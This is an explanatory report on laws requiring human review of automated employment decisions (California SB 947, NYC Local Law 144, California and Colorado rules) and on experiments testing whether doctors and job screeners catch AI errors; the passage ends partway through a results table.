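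Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the burden of proof shifts to the employer. It must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it met the duties to corroborate and give notice, which would be hard without records. The clause refers only to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and omits termination, apparently a leftover from an earlier draft. An employer's lawyer might argue that the clause therefore does not cover dismissals, though a dismissal for slow work is arguably disciplinary.

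### The notice and the employee's data

An employer that relied primarily on the software must give the employee a separate written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must be in plain language and include:

- the fact that the employer relied primarily on an automated decision system
- the fact that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output
- contact details for a person who can provide more information, and an explanation of the right to a description of the employee's data
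- the ban on retaliation

The notice does not have to name the reviewer, the software or the evidence the reviewer used. If the warehouse worker asks about her data, the employer must provide a "meaningful, objective description" of what the system used. A good description would include her weekly figures, which she could use to show that her output fell when the conveyor belt broke. A vaguer one might mention only "productivity data from four weeks". The act sets no deadline for the answer, and she would receive the notice only when she lost her job.

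A worker receives no notice if her employer calls its reliance on software minor. She also can't use SB 947 to demand a description of her data, because that right depends on primary reliance. The employer makes that judgment first, and she may never learn that software was involved, so she may never benefit from the favorable burden of proof.

### Retaliation and predictions about legal rights

Employers may not punish employees for using their rights under the act, complaining to the Labor Commissioner or cooperating with an investigation. This protects, for example, an employee who asks for a description of her data after a suspension, but it does not expressly protect a manager who refuses to follow the software. AB 2575 tried to address that problem in health care.

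The act also restricts some uses of software regardless of how much a human reviews them. An employer may not use it to break employment or civil rights laws, to infer characteristics such as an employee's religion or disability, or to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights". Tobey and colleagues call the last provision unique and broadly worded.

The clause may be narrower than it looks. The Assembly committee described a product called Perceptryx, which uses a "Union Vulnerability Index" to flag groups of workers or locations where a union might gain support. SB 7 and the June version of SB 947 both used "or" in this clause, so a prediction alone could have broken the rule. The enacted version uses "and", so an employer could argue that it may predict which workers will organize as long as it doesn't act against them. The June version would also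 have barred employers from using predictions about a worker's behavior, beliefs or intentions to make employment decisions, but legislators dropped that ban.

### From SB 7 to SB 947

SB 7 would also have required employers to tell workers about any automated system that affected decisions on matters such as pay, schedules, tasks or training, at least 30 days before first using it. Employers would have had to keep a list of all such systems and tell job applicants when software would help decide whom to hire.

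Legislators weakened SB 7 before it reached the governor by removing workers' rights to appeal automated decisions, correct errors in their data and sue. The amended bill passed the Assembly by 45 votes to 17 and the Senate by 28 to 9.

Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025. In his message, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses reproduces, he agreed that unregulated software could harm workers but gave three reasons for refusing to sign:

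- The notices would burden businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools".
- The limits on the software were too broad. Barring employers from using customer ratings as its main input, for instance, would remove a way to reward good workers.
- New privacy regulations would partly cover automated discipline and dismissal, and the state should see how well they worked before adding a law.

McNerney's new bill answered the first two objections, and legislators narrowed it further during 2026:

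| Subject | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Customer ratings as main input | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Review when reliance is primary | Review the output and any other relevant information | Conduct an independent investigation | Corroborate with the system's data or other information |
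| Output that fails the review | No stated consequence | Employer may not use it | Employer may not use it |
| Data for the worker | Copy covering 12 months | Copy covering 12 months, with details of the output and the supporting evidence | Description |

The most important loss was the requirement for an independent investigation. In the warehouse example, a reviewer who looked only at the scan log would have struggled to claim to have investigated independently. However, the enacted law is stronger than SB 7 in one respect, because SB 7 had no rule for what an employer had to do if the reviewer disagreed with the software.

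Newsom's third objection still applied when he signed SB 947. Businesses must comply with the privacy regulations on automated decisions from January 1, 2027, only six months before SB 947 takes effect. Politics may help explain his change of mind. *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that union leaders from several states began pressing him in February. They warned that his decisions on AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president.

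### The unions' case and the employers' case

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored both bills, argued that employers had always pushed for more output but software now let them do it faster, on a larger scale and in secret. Its coalition pointed to Amazon warehouses where algorithms set quotas that had led workers to skip bathroom breaks and safety measures. The coalition stressed that SB 947 would let employers keep their software and would require human oversight only when the stakes were highest.

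This argument is strongest on secrecy, because a worker can't dispute a score she has never heard of the way she could dispute a supervisor's claim that she was slow on Tuesday. The enacted law addresses this problem only when the employer admits to relying primarily on the software.

Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce said they understood the concern about people losing their jobs solely because of automated tools, but argued that the June bill was "not tailored to those scenarios" and also regulated low-risk uses. They said it would raise costs, expose even the smallest employers to lawsuits over any misstep, and discourage developing tools that could reduce bias in decisions.

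Some of these complaints fit SB 7 better than the final law. The Chamber estimated that SB 7 could cost up to $1 billion and objected that it covered even simple scheduling software (CalChamber, 2025). Under the final law, an employer that uses such software only to plan shifts doesn't have to send a notice or corroborate anything. Legislators also removed employees' right to sue from SB 947, which makes lawsuits less likely.

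The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday, made a better argument in a letter that August. It pointed out that nobody had defined when reliance becomes "primary", and that one dismissal could fall under civil rights rules, privacy rules and SB 947, each with a different test. According to the letter, the privacy agency had considered covering employers that rely heavily on software but keep a nominal human reviewer, and had deliberately decided against it.

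The unions could cite the same history in their own favor. If the privacy rules do not cover employers that have only a nominal reviewer, those employers' workers need another law. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether heavy reliance on software is dangerous when a human still makes the final decision, and the experience of Cigna's patients suggests that it can be.

The vagueness of "primarily" could hurt either employers or workers. A cautious employer can avoid most of the risk by corroborating every recommendation to dismiss someone, which might take a manager half an hour with a personnel file. Sending the notice is less comfortable, because the employer has to state in writing that it relied primarily on software. Some employers will probably avoid sending it by calling their reliance minor.

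After the signing, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) declared victory and described SB 947 as requiring human oversight and "corroborating data". In 2025, the sponsors of SB 7 wanted employers to provide "independent, corroborating evidence". The enacted law does not require the evidence to be independent.

### Penalties and exemptions

The Labor Commissioner may investigate violations, issue citations and sue, and public prosecutors may also bring cases. An earlier version required the commissioner to enforce the law, but the final version only authorizes the commissioner to do so. Amazon dismissed 300 people for low productivity in Baltimore. If an employer dismissed that many people without the required corroboration, and each dismissal counted as one violation, it would owe $150,000 in civil penalties, at $500 per violation.

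A court can order an employer to stop a practice and award punitive damages and attorney's fees. These remedies should worry a large employer more than the penalty, but employees depend on the commissioner or a prosecutor to seek them.

The commissioner's office may not have enough staff to handle many cases. For SB 7, it expected to spend at least $603,000 in the first year and $570,000 a year after that, and said it would need more money to handle more than "a few dozen" complaints annually. California has nearly 17 million wage and salary workers, and legislative staff thought a few dozen complaints was probably a low estimate. SB 947 has fewer duties to enforce, which may reduce the number of complaints.

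Unions and employers can opt out of SB 947 through a collective bargaining agreement. The agreement must waive the act explicitly, set wages and working conditions, and protect workers from "algorithmic management", a term the act does not define. The act also exempts software that employers need to meet certain federal requirements on aircraft development, defense or national security. Cities and counties can still pass stronger rules.

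The commissioner can also order temporary relief to preserve the status quo during an investigation. If that relief can include keeping an employee in her job, it could help the warehouse worker more than any penalty, provided she learns in time that software recommended her dismissal.

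## Hiring rules in New York City, California and Colorado: what counts as human involvement

SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. Other rules govern software that sorts job applications, and some of them exempt employers that give a human a large enough part in the decision. California's AB 3030 similarly exempts reviewed messages to patients.

Suppose 87 people apply for an accounting job. Software scores and ranks their applications, and a recruiter opens the top ten, interviews those applicants and hires one. Nobody at the company opens the application ranked 31st, whose author has the professional certificate the job requires but listed it under "education", while the software searched for it in another section.

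A human clearly chose the new accountant, but it is less clear that a human rejected the applicant ranked 31st. New York City, California and Colorado treat her case differently.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 is a 2021 city law, not a state law, but it has been in force long enough to have a track record. Since July 5, 2023, employers that use an automated employment decision tool to screen people for jobs in New York City have had three main duties: to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool (Langley, *NYC Local Law 144*, 2026).

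The audit compares how often the tool favors people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The law does not set a passing score or require a person to read any application. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

A human matters only to the question of whether the law applies. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), a tool is covered only if the employer uses its score, classification or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's regulations limit that phrase to three situations:

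- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer weighs the output with other criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that rests on other factors, including a person's judgment.

The recruiter in the example picks the top ten because the software ranked them there, so the law applies. The employer could avoid this by giving equal weight to the software's score, a skills test and years of experience. The software's score would then no longer outweigh the other factors, and the employer would not have to arrange an audit or give notice.

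The software's score can still decide who gets an interview. For example, if one applicant gets 90 points for the test, 90 for experience and 20 from the software, and another gets 75 on all three, the first averages about 67 and loses to the second. Without the software's score, the first would have won by 90 to 75.

#### Null compliance

Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the definition, and an employer that decides its tools don't meet it doesn't have to tell anyone. Wright, Muenster and colleagues studied the result in *Null Compliance* (2024). Their 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

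These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have used it but concluded that it fell outside the definition because their recruiters had enough discretion. An outsider cannot distinguish either group from employers that ignored the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, meaning the tool selected each group at more than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. That threshold is often used as a rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. The results may reflect how hiring tools generally perform, but employers with worse results also had a reason to decide that the law did not cover them.

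#### The state's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). The gap suggests that the department did not check closely, although the 17 were only potential violations.

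The department had particular trouble with employers that did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a summary from the Comptroller's office that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department also did little proactive enforcement and handled complaints inconsistently. Even a perfect complaints system would have missed most cases, because an applicant who never received a notice has little reason to complain about software.

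The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, and DLA Piper advised employers in January 2026 to prepare for stricter enforcement. The duties had not changed by June 2026, when Langley updated his summary. Penalties are still up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

Better inspections could catch an employer that hides its use of software alone to rank applicants, but they would not help applicants whose employer gives the software's score a third of the weight, since that employer is following the rules.

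### California's privacy regulations

The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decisionmaking technology base their test on what the human reviewer does, not on the weight of the score. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the rules apply only if software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Businesses must comply from January 1, 2027.

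For a human to count as involved, the reviewer must:

1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
2. review and analyze the output and any other relevant information
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

A recruiter who doesn't know whether a score of 62 is good fails the first condition. A recruiter who approves the software's list without looking at anything else fails the second. A junior assistant who must invite whoever the software selects fails the third.

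This test is more demanding than the Business Software Alliance implied when it told legislators that the agency had decided not to cover employers with a nominal human reviewer. A reviewer who merely approves the output does not meet the second condition, so the employer should still have to comply. But it is hard to prove that a reviewer merely approved the output, because the employer applies the test to itself and an applicant can't see how long the recruiter spent on the list.

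An employer that meets all three conditions has no duties under these rules. Any other employer must give applicants a notice before it uses the software, explaining what information affects the output and what part, if any, a human plays. It must also answer applicants who ask how the software processed their information, what output it produced and how the employer used that output.

The general duty to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human has an exception for hiring. An employer doesn't have to offer either if it uses the software solely to assess how well applicants could do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An applicant rejected without human involvement may therefore have no right to human review.

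The regulations do not cover most small employers. They apply only to businesses that have annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

#### One decision or 87

The recruiter in the example may or may not meet the test. She probably does for the ten people she interviews, because she reads their applications, talks to them and can turn down the one the software ranked first.

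The recruiter has seen at most a name and a rank for the other 77 applicants. The employer could argue that the only decision was whom to hire, and that a qualified recruiter made it after reviewing the ranking and ten full applications. She could have scrolled down and opened the 31st application.

The applicant in 31st place could reply that the employer made a separate decision about her. The second condition requires the reviewer to analyze the relevant information, and the most relevant information about an applicant is her application, which the reviewer was free to open but did not read. Her interpretation fits the text better, because authority and review are separate conditions and the employer is using the reviewer's authority to make up for the missing review.

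If she is right, the employer owed her a notice, and she can ask for her score. She might then learn that the software had not found her certificate. If the hiring exception applies, the employer still doesn't have to reconsider her. She could argue that software that overlooks a required certificate does not work for its purpose, but one mistake may not prove that.

### California's civil rights rules

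The California Civil Rights Council's employment regulations, which took effect on October 1, 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated decision systems. Involving a human doesn't exempt an employer. The definition of these systems includes a computational process that "facilitates human decision making", so it covers software that ranks applicants, even if a recruiter reads the list carefully. The regulations generally apply to employers with five or more employees, a far lower threshold than the one in the privacy regulations.

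These rules require the employer to keep the system's data for four years and make it liable if the software discriminates unlawfully, for example by ranking older applicants lower without a lawful justification. In such a case, both sides can use evidence of whether the employer tested the software for bias, how recently it did so and what it did about the results. The rules do not require the employer to notify the applicant, review her application or hear an appeal.

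The applicant in 31st place has no claim under these rules if the software simply searched the wrong section of her application. She might have a claim based on national origin if it made that mistake mainly with certificates from foreign institutions. She would have to find out about the mistake first, and the civil rights rules don't require the employer to tell her that software ranked her.

### Colorado's first law and its replacement

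Colorado gives applicants the clearest right to human review, but none had been able to use it by December 2026. SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, would have let people appeal an adverse decision about a job, a loan or another important matter if AI played a substantial part in it. The appeal would have had to allow for human review "if technically feasible". No appeal would have been required if it was not in the person's best interest, for instance because delay might endanger someone's life.

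That right never took effect. The legislature moved the starting date from February to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On April 27, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a lawsuit against the law continued (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. The House passed it 57 to 6, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, according to the legislative history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

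SB 26-189 applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. If an employer rejects the accountant on December 31, 2026, it has no obligations to her under either law.

#### When the 2026 law applies

Colorado's law covers software that "materially influences" a decision. To meet that definition, the software's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise changing how the employer decides.

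The ranked list seems to meet both parts. The recruiter's skill makes no difference, because the definition concerns how the software affected the outcome. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a research group on data policy, criticized this feature in its July comments to the state. It pointed out that, unlike Colorado's older privacy law, the new act makes no distinction based on how much independent judgment a system exercises. It argued that a predictive tool with meaningful human involvement poses less risk than an AI agent that takes a series of steps on its own.

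That point is fair for the ten finalists, whom the recruiter judges herself. It is much weaker for the other 77, who get the same result from a simple ranking tool with a human user as from a fully autonomous agent.

Colorado's act covers employers of any size, including nonprofits. Hospitals and other organizations subject to federal health privacy law are exempt from most of the act, as are many insurers in their insurance business. Neither exemption applies to hiring, so a hospital that ranks applicants for a nursing job has to comply.

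#### What the rejected applicant can ask for

Before using the software, the employer must give notice of it, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the employer must explain the decision and the software's role in it. The applicant can then ask how to correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to review and reconsider the decision.

She can correct a fact, such as the missing certificate, but not an opinion, prediction or score. By contrast, an applicant whom the software marked down for "low leadership potential" would have nothing factual to correct and would need the review.

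Unlike the 2024 law, SB 26-189 defines human review. Its definition of "meaningful human review" is the most detailed in any of the laws covered so far. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the available relevant primary evidence, and must not default to the software's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the tool's purpose and limitations, the types of data it used and the main factors behind the output.

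The accountant's application is the primary evidence, so a reviewer who looked only at her score would not comply. A reviewer who opened the application would have a good chance of seeing the certificate.

This definition is better, but the employer's duty is looser. The employer must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", whereas the 2024 law excused an employer only if human review was not technically feasible or an appeal was against the person's interest. Reading a job application is always technically feasible. If all 77 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took 15 minutes, the employer would need about 19 hours. A company that rejected 4,990 of 5,000 applicants would need nearly 1,250 hours and would have a stronger argument for refusing, although few people would probably ask.

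### Colorado's draft rules on human review

The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on the notices and applicants' rights by January 1, 2027. His office published a first draft on August 11, 2026, and an interim draft on October 6, and took comments until at least October 26 (Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The details below come from those drafts, so the final rules may differ.

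The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gives an example with the same numbers as the accounting job, in which an employer uses software to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interviews. The other 77 are entitled to notices, even if a human interviews all 10 finalists and makes the final choice. Because the software used a background report, the employer can add the required information to the notice it must already send under federal credit-reporting law.

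In another example, software recommends against promoting a developer, and two people review the recommendation. The employer must still send her a notice. Under California's privacy regulations, the employer would not have to send one if both reviewers did their job properly.

#### Standards for the reviewer

The August draft would regulate the review itself in unusual detail:

| Subject | Proposed requirement |
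|---|---|
| Independence | Where feasible, the reviewer did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did |
| Pressure | Upper management does not steer the reviewer, and the employer protects the reviewer from retaliation |
| Tools | No automated decision-making technology assists the review |
| Timing | The employer acknowledges the request within 10 days and answers within 45 |
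| Effect of the original decision | The employer suspends it during the review where possible |
| Records | The employer keeps the reviewer's identity and training, timestamps, the evidence available and written reasons |

The protection from retaliation resembles what California's AB 2575 would have given health care workers. Timestamps would fill a gap in SB 1120 and SB 947 by letting an investigator see, for example, whether a reviewer had confirmed 40 rejections in two minutes.

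The draft also has a large weakness in what it counts as meaningful review. In one example, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card because her credit score is too low. The reviewer checks that the software worked as designed and confirms the refusal without looking at the underlying evidence. The draft treats this as a meaningful review. An employer might similarly confirm that its ranking tool applied its criteria correctly, without judging whether the applicant would make a good accountant.

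The accountant could avoid this result by pointing to the certificate in her request. The draft says that when a request suggests the software lacked important information, the reviewer would likely have to consider the evidence the person supplies. To succeed, she would therefore have to guess what had gone wrong. The proposed right to see her data, including her final rank and everything the software used about her, would help.

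The employer has 30 days to send the notice and, under the draft, 45 days to answer her request, so she could wait 75 days even if she asks for a review on the day the notice arrives. By then someone else may have the job, unless the employer was able to hold it open.

The draft lists factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable, including the harm to the person, the cost and the employer's size. The employer would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. The draft presumes that a review is reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need. It gives housing as an example but does not say whether a job counts.

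#### The dispute over agreement with the software

The drafts would also make it harder for an employer to claim that its software had no influence. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the August version presumed material influence if the software produced an output such as a rank or score for the individual, the decision-maker reviewed that output or used it to screen what they saw, and the outcome matched it. The employer could rebut the presumption with evidence.

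The US Chamber of Commerce objected to a similar presumption in the October version. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued that it confuses correlation with causation, because it would cover a trained recruiter who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software. An employer with accurate software would therefore be worse off. He warned that this would remove the incentive to have humans review anything.

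Crenshaw is right that agreement alone doesn't show that the software influenced anyone. His warning about incentives is less convincing. By his own account, an employer can rebut the presumption by showing that someone independently reviewed substantial information, which gives the employer a reason to conduct and record such a review.

The objection also fails for applicants ranked below tenth. The recruiter reached no conclusion about them, so she cannot have independently reached the same one.

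Crenshaw also wanted the state to exclude tools that apply fixed rules people set in advance, such as rejecting anyone without a required license. The October draft already lets employers use consistently applied cut-offs to rebut the presumption. The software makes no judgment when it applies such a rule, but it still has to read the application correctly. If the employer had told it to reject everyone without the certificate, the same error would have led it to reject the accountant.

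Crenshaw argued that the draft's human review requirements went beyond the act, which he described as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. The draft does add requirements, such as the independent reviewer, but his description omits three that are already in the act: the duty to consider primary evidence, the duty not to default to the output, and access to information about how the software works.

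#### Enforcement

Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties, so applicants can't sue under the act. Until 2030, he must usually give an employer 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. In a letter with the October draft, his office promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. The Chamber still wanted at least a year's delay, because the promise does not bind the office.

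The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the act in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the work would require an additional two-fifths of a full-time position. That is too little staff time to check many rejections. Unlike in New York, though, applicants should receive a notice that software played a part, which gives them a basis for a complaint.

### The applicants nobody sees

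The four sets of rules would treat the applicant in 31st place as follows, if she applied in 2027 to an employer large enough for all of them to cover:

| Rules | Can the recruiter's involvement take the employer outside them? | What the applicant can get |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yes, if the ranking counts for no more than another criterion and does not overrule other conclusions | Notice of the tool and a published bias audit, but no human review |
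| California privacy regulations | Yes, if the recruiter meets the three conditions | Notice and her score, but perhaps no appeal because of the hiring exception |
| California civil rights rules | No | A discrimination claim if the facts support one |
| Colorado | Only if the ranking did not materially influence the outcome | Notice, correction of facts, and human review if commercially reasonable |

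Only Colorado gives her a reasonable prospect that someone will read her application, and only if she asks.

SB 1120 lets an insurer's software approve a scan but not refuse it. Hiring reverses this. In the accounting example, the recruiter checks only the applicants the software ranked highly, and the rest are rejected unreviewed. She will probably notice if a poor candidate was ranked third, because she will meet that person, but she has no occasion to notice that a good one was ranked 31st.

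The employer won't learn of the mistake either. It can measure how well its new accountant performs, but not how well the people it never interviewed would have performed. A recruiter could read ten randomly chosen applications from the other 77 to see what the software was missing. She would have a 13% chance of finding the accountant with the certificate, and a better chance of finding a fault that affected many applicants. None of the four sets of rules expressly requires her to do this check.

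## Do human reviewers catch AI errors? The experiments

A human-review requirement makes decisions more accurate only if reviewers notice when the AI is wrong. In experiments, doctors and people who screen job applications missed many AI errors. They also rejected some correct AI outputs, which can cancel out the benefit of catching errors.

### A simple model of review

Suppose an AI system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. Reviewers correct a share *c* of those errors, but they also wrongly reverse a share *f* of the correct decisions. After review, the share of wrong decisions is:

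*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the new errors they introduce. The table shows what happens to 10,000 decisions if reviewers catch 40% of errors and wrongly reverse 1% of correct decisions. Both percentages are illustrative.

| AI's error rate | AI errors | Errors reviewers miss | Errors reviewers add | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
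| 5% | 500 | 300 | 95 | 3.95% |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 99 | 1.59% |

The same reviewers reduce errors by a fifth when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, but increase them by more than half when it is wrong 1% of the time. With these inputs, review reduces errors only when the AI's error rate is above about 2.4%. A reviewer who approves every decision leaves the error rate unchanged.

The value of review depends on how harmful errors are as well as how frequent they are. In the 1% case, reviewers correct 40 errors and add 99. Many people would accept that result if the 40 were refusals of scans that patients needed and the 99 were approvals of scans they didn't need. Review would then be worthwhile if a wrongful refusal did at least two and a half times as much harm as an unnecessary scan.

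Neither *c* nor *f* is a fixed human trait. For example, reviewers may pay less attention as the AI becomes more reliable (automation complacency), which would lower *c*.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The most direct way to measure *c* is to give doctors advice that the researchers know is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in one group's recommendations for three of the six cases and planted none in the other group's.

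Physicians given flawed advice in half their cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The loss on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large, since the advice in the other half was sound. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

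This trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes a simulation with 223 health professionals that suggests it is. Correct advice greatly improved their accuracy, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to fill in the model. In the experiment, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone first, then saw the answer and cited sources from an AI system called CORA, and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

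The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%. The physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of those 92, so *c* was about 34%. They finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, so *f* was about 10%. In nearly all of those 67, they had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's. CORA made the physicians more accurate, but their final error rate of 17.4% was still higher than CORA's own 12.5%.

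Physicians resisted bad advice much more often when they thought the citations didn't support it. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign convincing citations, but the gap is wide. If an insurer's software attaches a passage from a clinical guideline to each recommended refusal, the reviewing physician might similarly be less likely to overrule a wrong one.

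Earlier experiments on automation bias found similar or lower catch rates. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rates were 79.7% and 19.8%.

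Reviewers therefore caught between about 20% and 46% of the AI's errors in the mammography study and 34% in the CORA study. In the test of AI-drafted patient messages, doctors caught about a third. The 40% catch rate in the illustrative model is near the top of this range.

### Doctors with and without current models

Other trials plant no errors and compare doctors who have an AI model with doctors who don't. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, expanded in 2026) reports one of the largest. In that trial, 101 US generalist physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. They wrote two plans without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they liked, in varying order.

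Plans written with access to AI scored higher than those written without it, but still lower than those of leading AI models working alone. In cases where physicians used the model, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it, and they rejected or overlooked many of its appropriate recommendations. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their plans, including those that weren't useful, the combined plans would have outscored both their own and the model's. The physicians therefore knew things that the model had missed.

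The scoring may exaggerate this gap because it favored complete written plans and often counted an action as missing if the physician implied it without stating it. A busy doctor who writes three lines may know that a follow-up visit is needed but not write it down.

Wu and colleagues also tested 20 AI models and four clinical AI tools without doctors. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. Reviewers can easily miss omissions, as they can when reading AI summaries of an injured worker's records.

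In another randomized trial from 2026, Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone.

These gains are larger than those in the early trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), half of the 50 physicians had access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In a later trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

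Distrusting AI can do as much harm as deferring to it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in a 2023 radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. A law that simply encouraged reviewers to disagree with AI more often could therefore increase errors.

### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

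Reviewers may also become less able to catch errors as they get used to AI. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined this using data from four centers in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors still performed some colonoscopies without AI, so the researchers could compare their unaided work before and after AI's introduction.

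The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided colonoscopies in the three months after. The fall remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients.

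The AI may not have caused the whole decline. This was an observational study, and the patients before and after may have differed in ways nobody measured. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which affects how much they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out to Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, from 795 to 1,382. Doctors might have missed more growths simply because the extra work left them tired or hurried. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

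Patients seem to benefit while the AI is on. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. The danger comes when the AI is off or misses something, because the doctor must then rely on a skill that may have weakened.

If the effect is real, it weakens laws like AB 1979 that protect clinicians' independent judgment. A hospital could let its doctors disagree freely with the software, and they could still get worse at knowing when to do so. Three months of data from one procedure can't show whether this happens to physicians who review records for insurers.

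### People who screen job applications

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington experiment, tested whether people correct an AI system's racial bias. It analyzed 1,526 screening decisions that 528 online participants made for jobs in 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were equally qualified Black, Hispanic or Asian men, and the fifth was unqualified. Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose more people from one racial group than the other.

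The participants first chose without AI. They then saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favored white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
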